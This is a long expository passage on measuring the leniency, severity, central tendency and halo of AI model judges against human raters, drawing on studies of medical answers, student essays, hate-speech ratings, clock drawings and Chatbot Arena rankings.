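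A large enough study will find some difference between almost any two raters. To avoid labelling every judge lenient or harsh, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. A common choice corresponds to odds ratios between about 0.84 and 1.20.

### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used ordinal regression to compare five model judges with six clinicians from a Rwandan hospital. Five models and a local clinician had answered 524 questions of the kind that Rwandan community health workers ask, producing about 3,000 answers. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context.

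The clinicians worked in two groups of three, and each group took half of the questions. Two members of each group scored the answers independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point while the third supervised. The researchers dropped 18 cases that the clinicians couldn't resolve. The reference scores therefore reflect negotiation between pairs of clinicians, and the study can't show how the judges compare with clinicians who score alone. The judges received the same rubric, four examples with human scores, and an instruction not to let an answer's length affect its score.

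Before comparing the raters, the team set a rule for labelling each judge. The regression gives a probability distribution for the judge's odds ratio relative to the clinicians, and the label depends on where that distribution lies.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | At least 95% probability that the odds ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25 |
| Lenient | At least 95% probability that it is above 1.25 |
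| Harsh | At least 95% probability that it is below 0.80 |
| Inconclusive | None of the above |

For a single criterion, the same rule applies to the difference in expected score, with limits of −0.20 and +0.20 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, with an odds ratio of 5.81 (95% interval 5.37 to 6.29), and GPT-5 was harsher, at 0.33 (0.31 to 0.34). If the clinicians gave an answer the top mark half the time, these ratios mean that Gemini would do so 85% of the time and GPT-5 25%. Two open-weight models, MedGemma and GPT-OSS, were also more lenient than the clinicians.

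Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, at 0.88, but its interval of 0.71 to 1.08 extended below 0.80, so the result was inconclusive. The interval also included 1, so an ordinary significance test would have found no difference between Claude and the clinicians. That would not prove that they score alike, because the data are also compatible with a noticeably harsh judge.

The overall ratios hide a lot of variation between criteria. Claude was equivalent to the clinicians on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 was harsh on eight. Claude's overall ratio was close to 1 partly because its errors went in both directions and cancelled out.

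On some criteria, nearly all the judges were too lenient. All five gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians thought some answers fell short. Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, but the judges were not consistently too lenient when answers left out important information.

Combining judges helped only a little. The best combination, a weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma, was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria. A simple average of all five judges was equivalent on one. Williams and colleagues chose the weights to match the human scores on these same criteria, so even five may be an overestimate.

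The offsets also changed with the language of the answers. MedGemma was more lenient in Kinyarwanda than in English, and its average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS were both harsher in Kinyarwanda, which moved GPT-5 0.12 points further from the clinicians' scores and GPT-OSS 0.13 points closer. An evaluator who had measured these judges only in English would have the wrong offsets for Kinyarwanda.

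### The many-facet Rasch model

The fullest of the standard methods estimates a separate value for every output, every criterion and every rater at the same time. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests, and a "facet" is anything that systematically affects the scores. Niu and colleagues give the equation as

ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

The left side compares the probabilities of two neighbouring scores. Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that output n gets score k on criterion i from rater j, and the denominator is the probability of the next score down.

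| Term | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Bₙ | How good output n is |
| Dᵢ | How hard it is to score well on criterion i |
| Cⱼ | How severe rater j is |
| Fₖ | How hard it is, for any output and rater, to get score k rather than k − 1 |

Cⱼ is positive for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one, which is the opposite of the sign convention for severity in the additive equation for a score. All the terms are in logits, the units of log odds. Suppose an output's quality is 1.2, the criterion's difficulty is 0.4, and the threshold for the step from 3 to 4 is 0.3. If the rater's severity is 0, the log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so a 4 is 1.65 times as likely as a 3. If the rater's severity is 1, the log odds fall to −0.5, and a 4 is 0.61 times as likely as a 3.

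The raters don't all need to score the same outputs, but the outputs they score must link them. If people scored only model A's answers and the judge scored only model B's, low scores for B could be due to weak answers or a severe judge, and there would be no way to calculate which. A rater who scored some of each would link the two sets of scores. Niu and colleagues warn that the severity estimates are only meaningful if the statistical model fits the data. The basic equation gives each rater one severity for all outputs and criteria, but a model judge's severity often varies across them.

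Severity also needs a zero point. Software often sets the average rater's severity to zero, so a "lenient" judge is one that is more lenient than the rest of the panel. Adding another judge then changes every rater's value. To compare judges with people, the analyst can set the human raters' severity to zero instead.

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten models with two certified human raters on 120 essays by American students of Chinese, with the average rater's severity set to zero. For overall scores, Gemini 2.0 was the harshest at 1.25 logits, while the two people were at −0.81 and −0.20. All ten models were harsher than the first person, but some were more lenient than the second, so the choice of human reference would have changed whether some models were labelled lenient or harsh. Severity also depended on the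 criterion. Compared with the rest of the panel, DeepSeek V3 was lenient about whether students completed the task (−0.30) and harsh about their language (0.54). The sample included only 30 students.

Extra terms in the statistical model can show whether a judge's severity is the same throughout a rubric. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments to measure how hateful the comments were, on a scale already set by human ratings. All nine were less severe than the median human rater. A high score here means a hateful comment, so a "lenient" rater flags comments more readily and would be a strict moderator.

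A model's severity varied with the question. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models readily rated comments as hate speech, but less readily as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Asking the ten questions in reverse order also made four of the nine models significantly more severe.

A model judge can still disagree with people after its severity is removed from its scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 small open-weight judges, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. With severity removed, the two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest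 judges.

Cong and colleagues then looked at the residuals, the gaps between the actual scores and those the model predicts. People and judges had large residuals on different summaries, even in the comparison of experts with larger judges, where the rank correlation was 0.09. The judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source. A judge with an offset of zero may still be unreliable on a criterion like this.

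### Twelve judges of school essays

Sunkavalli's audit measured severity with both the Rasch model and plain average differences, and both methods ranked the judges in the same order. It covered the 977 Brazilian exam essays and 1,400 English school essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the scores. The table shows results for six of the twelve judges on the Brazilian essays.

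| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Eleven of the twelve model judges were harsher than the human reference, and the most lenient and the harshest judges were 219 points apart (95% interval 212 to 226). Someone who chose a judge by its correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, whose scores averaged 147 points below the human ones.

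The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the raters. Their scores affect how many of the twelve judges count as harsh, currently eleven, but not the 219-point spread, which compares the judges with one another. If the raters were 60 points too generous, seven judges would be harsh and five lenient.

The English essays provide a better reference, since two trained raters had scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range on any of the four sets. All eleven judges that scored these essays were harsher than the human raters on every set, by 12% to 31% of the range on average. (The twelfth judge became unavailable partway through the study, when its provider restricted access to it.)

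Running a judge several times can't reveal its leniency, because averaging more runs makes its scores steadier without changing how lenient they are. Nine of the twelve judges gave reproducible scores from a single run, and the other three needed two runs.

### Versions and rubrics

A judge's severity can change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

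| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had scored one year group with Sonnet 4.5 and the next with Sonnet 4.6, scores would have dropped by 133 points even if the students' writing hadn't changed. Sonnet's correlation with the human scores rose slightly at the same time, from 0.51 to 0.53. All the models ran on one company's servers, so changes in the surrounding software may have contributed.

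Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. Monitoring agreement can therefore warn of a change in severity, but it doesn't show the direction or size of that change.

Scoring the same outputs with a judge's old and new versions shows how much its leniency has changed. Because the two versions' scores are compared essay by essay, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. This check needs no new human scores, but determining whether the new version is lenient or harsh still requires a human reference.

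The rubric also affects severity. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau was 0.89), but rewording the English instructions changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

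Williams and colleagues found little equivalence, although they point out that GPT-4.1 had matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested in HealthBench. The type of rubric may also explain this difference. HealthBench asks yes-or-no questions written for each conversation, while Williams and colleagues used the same eleven general criteria for every answer. The two studies also used different judges, so the rubric may not be the whole explanation.

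A judge's offset in one study is therefore a poor guide to its offset in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but on the English ones its scores were lower than the human raters' by 19% of the score range. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest of ten models on the Chinese essays, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the most lenient of five on the Rwandan medical answers. Model judges are not consistently lenient or harsh across these results, so an evaluator who needs to know the direction of a judge's bias has to measure it for the specific model version and rubric.

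## Is a lenient judge wrong, or is the human strict?

Suppose one person and one model judge score the same outputs, and the judge's average is 0.4 points higher. The judge may be 0.4 points too generous, the person may be 0.4 points too strict, or each may be off by 0.2 in opposite directions. All three explanations fit the same scores, because the scores only reveal a difference:

judge's average − person's average = judge's severity − person's severity

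Adding the same number to the judge's and the human's severities leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the scores alone can't show whether the judge is lenient or the human is strict. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Scoring a thousand more outputs would measure the 0.4 difference more precisely but wouldn't solve this problem.

A second human rater can help show whether the judge is lenient or the first rater is strict. If the second rater's average is close to the first's, the judge is probably the outlier, and if it is close to the judge's, the first rater is probably strict. The number of raters needed depends on how much their severity varies. Suppose the severities of suitable raters have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. One rater's average then estimates the average of all suitable raters with a 95% margin of ±0.59, so a gap of 0.4 between the judge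 and that rater could easily be due to the rater's strictness. The margin is ±0.42 with two raters and ±0.34 with three, so three are enough to show that a judge who scores 0.4 points above their average is more lenient than people in general.

On one set of Sunkavalli's English essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the first of two trained raters failed 4% of the essays that the second had passed. The median model judge failed 66% of them. If only one person had scored the essays, a reader might have suspected that person of being too generous. Since the two raters agree so closely, it is much more likely that the judges are unusually harsh.

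In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, by contrast, two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave scores 23 and 9.5 points higher (out of 100) than the average of nine people. The nine agreed almost perfectly, so one strict person can't explain the gap.

However, people can share a mistake, especially if they trained together. To test whether the judge is wrong, rather than just different from people, an evaluator can plant errors. For example, they could put the wrong notice period into a sound answer to a tenant's question and have the judge score both versions. If the rubric deducts a point for a wrong fact, the score should fall by a point. If it barely falls, the judge missed the error. If it falls by a full point but both scores are still 0.4 above the person's, the judge detected the error and just scores more generously. Questions with known answers work in a similar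 way.

### Three experts and three models

*LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, July 2026) compares expert scores with those of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on 101 health messages about antimicrobial resistance (germs becoming resistant to the drugs that treat them). Language models wrote the messages, and the experts scored them before the three models did. The rubric gave 1 to 5 points for each of five criteria: reliability of information, quality of information, contribution to tackling resistance, persuasiveness and overall quality. The median total was 16 out of 25 for the experts, 18 for Claude and Gemini, and 19 for ChatGPT.

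In their abstract, Di Pumpo and colleagues describe the models as "systematically overestimating" the quality of the messages. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the gap isn't evidence that either side is right.

Three experts rated the messages, so the gap doesn't depend on one person's judgment. But the comparison uses one human score per message, which hides how strict each expert was. For example, experts who gave totals of 12, 18 and 18 would average 16, and Claude and Gemini would then match two of the three. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.81 on Gwet's AC2, a relative of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. One expert may therefore have scored differently from the other two, although other patterns would also fit. The experts' separate averages would help settle the question without new ratings. If all three were well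 below 18, one strict expert would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The gap also changed direction between criteria. All three models scored the messages' contribution to tackling resistance much more generously than the experts did. On quality of information, Claude and Gemini were harsher than the experts (odds ratios of 0.51 and 0.40), and ChatGPT didn't differ significantly from them. Neither generally lenient models nor generally strict experts would produce this pattern. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable, but they didn't test this, and it doesn't explain the harsher scores for quality of information.

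### When people are the lenient ones

Human scores can be too generous when someone's pay depends on them. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) reused an experiment in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each supervisor saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average and spread for all workers, and gave a rating from 0 to 100. The rating was meant to match the worker's success rate over all ten pages, and the researchers could check it against the true rate.

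Some supervisors knew that the worker would receive a bonus of up to $2, depending on the rating. For the same page result, they gave ratings 9.7 points higher than supervisors whose ratings didn't affect pay. Rilke and Sliwka then gave GPT-5-mini the same information and instructions. Its ratings were the same whether or not the prompt mentioned a bonus. Its average error was also smaller than the supervisors', by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one.

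Supervisors who weren't deciding a bonus were about right on average, although individuals varied a lot. Their ratings imply a score of 42.7 for a worker whose page result was 42.5%, the overall average. Supervisors who were deciding bonuses were too lenient, so a researcher who compared the model only with them would have wrongly concluded that it was about 10 points too harsh.

This task suited a language model because a good rating required little more than combining two numbers sensibly. The result doesn't show that a model would judge legal advice better than people would. Scores for AI outputs also don't usually affect anyone's pay, though employees who score their own company's model may feel a similar pressure.

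### Faults that the judge misses

A judge may be lenient because it doesn't know enough to spot errors. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. When the average human and model scores differed by more than a tenth of the scale, the disagreement was typically about one factual claim or niche detail. Li and colleagues think the models missed these details. But the students weren't specialists, so in some cases the mistake may have been theirs.

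Missing local knowledge might also explain why the five judges in the Rwandan study found almost no demographic bias in answers that clinicians had marked down for it. An evaluator could test this by giving the judges the missing information, such as which drugs a local clinic stocks, and having them rescore the answers. If their scores fall to the human level, they probably lacked that knowledge. An irrelevant note of the same length would be a useful control, since any change to a prompt can shift the scores.

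In a test similar to planting errors, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five set levels of quality, then had a separate copy of the model rate them without giving it the levels. When it rated applications one at a time, on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or 3 instead of a 1. It rated the good ones more accurately.

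This looks like leniency towards weak work, but the quality levels were only instructions to the model that wrote the applications. If the model was asked for a bottom-fifth application and wrote a better one, a rating of 2 could be correct. A planted error, such as a qualification that contradicts the applicant's dates of study, would be a better test, because anyone can confirm it is there.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

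Some raters avoid the highest and lowest scores, a habit known as central tendency. On a 1-to-5 scale, a judge that never gives a 1 or a 5 will look lenient on bad outputs and harsh on excellent ones. The average gap between its scores and the human scores therefore depends on how many outputs of each kind are in the test.

Sometimes we can tell that a judge's scores are skewed without knowing the right score for any single item. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort the chief executives of S&P 500 companies into fifths by performance. It put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next one up. Each fifth should contain 20% by definition, so many ratings must have been too high. The ratings also depended on the instructions and information the model was given. When it rated workers on a typing task, it used all five scores if each score stood for a fifth of the workers. But when the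 labels were vague, such as "meets expectations", it put 56.5% of the workers in the middle category.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a medical test. Doctors sometimes ask patients to draw a clock to check for cognitive impairment, and score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. Human raters gave 97 drawings a 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. The raters gave 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4.

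The two ends of the scale seem to need different explanations. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that people had scored 0, but to only 2 of the 100 that people had scored 1. It could evidently tell the two groups apart but was reluctant to give the lowest score. At the top, it probably couldn't tell a 4 from a 5. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those that people had scored 4. Zhang and colleagues see this as more evidence that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores, but a judge that could see the difference and rarely gave 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings.

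Zhang and colleagues also tested two possible causes of GPT-5's scoring errors. The first was a lack of examples showing what each score looked like. Adding thirty scored drawings raised accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. The second was caution about medical verdicts, but removing the medical language from the prompt lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

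Central tendency, the habit of avoiding extreme scores, explains little of the gap in the infection-control study. The models rarely gave the lowest score (7 of 1,515 scores, against 59 of 505 for the experts), but they gave the top score more often than the experts did (15% against 3%). Based on the published counts, the average score per criterion was 3.03 for the experts and 3.62 to 3.74 for the models. Changing every expert score of 1 to a 2 would raise the experts' average by only 0.12, so most of the gap of 0.6 to 0.7 comes from the models' higher scores across the rest of the scale.

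### Regression to the mean

Researchers often look for this compression by grouping outputs by human score and calculating the judge's offset in each group. This method would make even a perfect judge look lenient on weak outputs and harsh on strong ones.

The reason is that human scores contain errors. The outputs with the lowest scores include some that the person undervalued, so on average they are better than their scores suggest. Likewise, the outputs with the highest scores include some that the person overvalued. If r is the reliability of the person's scores and the relationship is a straight line, then

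average true quality of outputs scored h = mean + r × (h − mean)

Suppose the mean is 3.5 and r is 0.6. Outputs that the person scored 2 average 2.6 in true quality, and those the person scored 5 average 4.4. A judge that scored every output correctly would appear 0.6 points too lenient on the first group and 0.6 points too harsh on the second.

The typing experiment shows the same effect with real numbers. GPT-5-mini's ratings were almost exactly 20.2 + 0.525 × the worker's page result. A worker who got 10% on the page received about 25, and one who got 90% received about 67. An extreme result on one page is partly luck, and these ratings were close to the best possible estimates of the workers' true success rates. They look generous to weak workers and harsh to strong ones only when compared with the page results. The rating equals the page result at 42.5%, the average for all workers,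 as the formula predicts.

These errors cancel out over a whole set of outputs, so regression to the mean can't explain an overall gap such as 16 against 18. It does matter when a study compares offsets at different levels of quality or looks only at outputs that a person failed.

In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Each essay had only one human score, so the judges' errors couldn't be separated from the human rater's. The English essays allowed a better test because each had two independent raters. Sunkavalli grouped these essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The first rater's errors affect which group an essay falls into, but the second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping and average out within each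 group. A perfect judge would therefore show no tendency to score weak essays higher, or strong essays lower, than the second rater did.

All eleven judges showed real compression on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge became more lenient as the essays improved. The compression in the Brazilian scores may also be partly real, but the published figures probably exaggerate it.

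The clock-drawing study also grouped outputs by their human score. For comparison, it included an image model trained on human-scored drawings, whose scores were subject to the same errors in the human labels. That model erred towards the middle of the scale on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Only the difference of 8.4 percentage points is good evidence of a tendency specific to GPT-5.

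### Numbers, halo and rubric format

A judge may also respond to the numbers on a scale as well as to their descriptions. To test this, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. Since judges don't always repeat their own scores, Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice and subtracted:

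effect of reversal = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between ordinary and reversed runs

On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same score 90% of the time when it scored again with the ordinary rubric, but only 65% of the time when the rubric's numbers were reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbers had an effect larger than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

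The same experiment can show whether a bias toward high numbers makes a judge lenient, which these agreement rates don't show. Suppose the judge would give an output a score of q based on the rubric alone, and its bias toward high numbers adds n. The ordinary rubric then gives q + n. On the reversed scale, where high numbers mean poor work, the converted score is q − n. Half the difference between the average scores on the two scales is the part of the leniency that comes from this bias, and averaging each output's two scores removes it. This assumes that the bias is equally strong on both scales, which may not be true. Still, averaging the two brought individual scores closer to human ratings in 13 of the 14 cases that Kim and colleagues tested, although some of the gains were too small to be certain.

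The range of the scale made less difference. Li and colleagues had humans and models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Although the 0–10 scale gave the lowest agreement overall, it gave the highest on MT-Bench. To test whether the range is causing a gap between human and model scores, an evaluator can use two ranges and check whether the gap stays the same as a share of the range.

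A halo effect could also make a judge lenient on some criteria. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono et al., 2026), eight experts scored 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. They gave one model's summaries an average of 4.86 for fluency but 4.07 for relevance. A judge that also gave these summaries 4.86 for relevance because they were fluent would be about 0.8 points too lenient.

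Baumgärtel and colleagues compared experts' scores with those of a panel of three model judges. The panel's scores for each criterion had an average correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores for the same criterion and 0.85 with their scores for the other criteria. The researchers concluded that the panel was measuring overall quality rather than the four criteria separately. They may be right, but these summaries were a poor test because two of the four models that wrote them were much better than the other two on every criterion. Even a judge that scored each criterion independently would have had high correlations across criteria. The correlations between the experts' own scores for different criteria would be a fairer baseline.

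Sunkavalli made such a comparison on two sets of English essays, measuring halo by how closely the scores for different criteria moved together after allowing for essay quality. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. Sunkavalli added this check after an earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, and considers the question open. In a separate test on the Brazilian essays, scoring each criterion in its own request roughly halved the judge's halo.

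Separate requests can reduce halo, but they may also make the scores less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting model judges on four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the judge a single rubric reduced error the most, while splitting the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Before attributing an offset to either the judge or the person, an evaluator should try a second format on the same outputs. If the offset changes a lot, some of it comes from the format.

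### When the judge may be right

When a human and a model judge disagree, the human score can be the wrong one. GPT-5-mini was closer to the truth than the human supervisors, even when no bonus was at stake. Dev and colleagues found that, measured against expert grades, model judges with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases. If the only human scorer isn't an expert, the model judge may be better.

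In the biomedical study, the panel of judges had an average correlation of 0.87 with the experts' average, while a typical expert's correlation with the average of the other experts was 0.82. This is weaker evidence in favour of the judges because the panel's score was the median of three judges, which removes some of the noise that a single expert's score contains.

The best evidence that a judge is right would come from outputs whose correct scores are known. If there are none, independent experts can score the outputs on which the person and the judge disagree, without seeing either score. If the experts' scores were closer to the judge's on 28 of 40 such outputs (70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 84%), that would be good evidence that the judge is usually closer to expert opinion when the person and the judge disagree. The experts shouldn't see the judge's explanations either,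 because a fluent one could persuade them of a wrong score. They should also score some outputs on which the person and the judge agreed, since both may have missed the same fault.

For some criteria, experts' opinions aren't the best standard. Claude and Gemini rated the antimicrobial messages as much more persuasive than the experts did, while ChatGPT didn't differ significantly from the experts. More expert ratings would show what experts find persuasive, but the messages were meant to influence the public. A trial that measured whether readers changed their minds about antibiotics would better show who was right.

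## When does the choice of scorer change the ranking?

If a model judge scores every model higher than human raters do by about the same amount, readers can tell which model is best without deciding whether the judge is lenient or the raters are strict.

### Uniform and differential leniency

In the running example, with weights of 60/20/20, people ranked the models A, B, C. The table adds scores from two invented model judges.

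| Model | People | First judge | Offset | Second judge | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.76 | 4.16 | +0.40 | 3.96 | +0.20 |
| B | 3.72 | 4.12 | +0.40 | 4.12 | +0.40 |
| C | 3.40 | 3.80 | +0.40 | 3.80 | +0.40 |
| Average | 3.63 | 4.03 | +0.40 | 3.96 | +0.33 |

The first judge adds 0.4 to every model, which is uniform leniency, and its ranking matches the human one. The second judge is less lenient on average but puts B first, because it adds less to A than to the others. This is differential leniency. For any two models,

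judge's lead of A over B = human lead of A over B + (offset for A − offset for B)

For the second judge, this is 0.04 + (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.16, so A falls behind B. The average offset doesn't appear in the equation, so subtracting it (0.33) from all the second judge's scores would bring them level with the human scores on average but still leave B first. Restoring the order would take a separate correction for each model.

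A judge that favoured B over A by only 0.05 would swap them, but C would stay last unless a judge favoured it over one of the others by more than 0.32. A's lead over B in the human ratings was also well within the margin of error, so a judge that reversed it would not contradict an established difference.

### Rankings that survived

Gemini 2.5 Pro and two horticultural experts ranked five systems in the same order in *A condition-aware retrieval-augmented decision support framework for tomato cultivation management* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The systems look up documents and use them to answer questions about growing tomatoes. Gemini scored the answers from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the documents, correctness and usefulness. The experts scored responses to 40 of the questions without knowing which system had produced each answer. Gemini's scores were higher than the experts' by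 0.51 points for faithfulness, 0.38 for correctness and 0.36 for usefulness.

The design made this result likely. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for all five systems, which differed only in the documents they retrieved, so the judge had little chance to favour one model's writing style. The best system also led the runner-up by 0.63 to 0.92 points, depending on the criterion, in the judge's scores for all 120 questions. The runner-up could be the real winner only if the judge had favoured the leading system by more than the judge's average leniency.

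The evidence is more mixed in *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which replaced one model judge with another. Its benchmark tests whether models can answer questions about a person from photographs, voice recordings and text, and whether they decline to answer when that person isn't in the material. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to the 391 answerable items. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged them instead, most of the 11 models got lower scores, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66.

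The correlation was 0.91 on the benchmark's main measure, which also includes 359 unanswerable items. A keyword search scores those items, so changing the judge could not affect nearly half of that measure. The lower correlation is therefore the better guide to how much the judge matters.

### Rankings that changed

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a larger test against human votes, using 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems from Chatbot Arena and leaving out ties. Five models judged every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in advance, although they later dropped a sixth judge. They expected the judges to rank the systems much as the voters did, even while disagreeing with many individual votes. They predicted a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, but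 it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku show that a judge can match individual votes poorly and still rank the systems well. One visitor's vote is noisy, but each pair of systems had about 120 votes, so much of the noise averaged out. These two small, cheap models came closer to the human ranking than the larger Claude models did, so their preferences are more like those of Arena voters, who may not be right. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

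Collecting more verdicts from the same judge often didn't bring it into agreement with the voters. The voters clearly preferred one system over the other in 23 pairs. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably agreed with the voters on 22 of those pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to agree reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. If a judge prefers the system that voters like less, more verdicts only make the disagreement clearer.

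Model judges did worse in *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025). In that study, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing compared 11,012 pairs of short insights and campaign ideas for well-known brands, written by 16 models. Three model judges then compared the same pairs, each using three different prompts. The Spearman correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the prompt and the type of task. On marketing insights, changing only the prompt raised GPT-4o's correlation with the human ranking from 0.17, with a prompt based on an agency's creative brief, to 0.52, with one adapted from a creative-writing benchmark.

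Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human ranking. The practitioners' favourite model would beat their least favourite only 61% of the time, and the models' win rates against an average opponent spanned only about 11 percentage points. Each model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons per type of task, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 points. A new group of practitioners would probably have ranked the middle models in a different order, so even a judge with exactly the practitioners' average taste would not have had a correlation of 1. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges shouldn't rank models for this kind of work. That seems right for these judges, but the correlations exaggerate how much the judges' tastes differ from the practitioners'.

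### What a second judge adds

An evaluator without human scores might repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust only the conclusions that both judges reach. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems for which voters had a clear preference. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion if it preferred one system significantly more often, and as correct if the voters preferred the same system.

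| Judge or judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku shared would have removed six of Luna's seven wrong ones. Adding Flash-Lite to Haiku changed nothing, and adding Luna to Haiku would have removed 15 correct conclusions but kept Haiku's only wrong one, because all three judges made that mistake.

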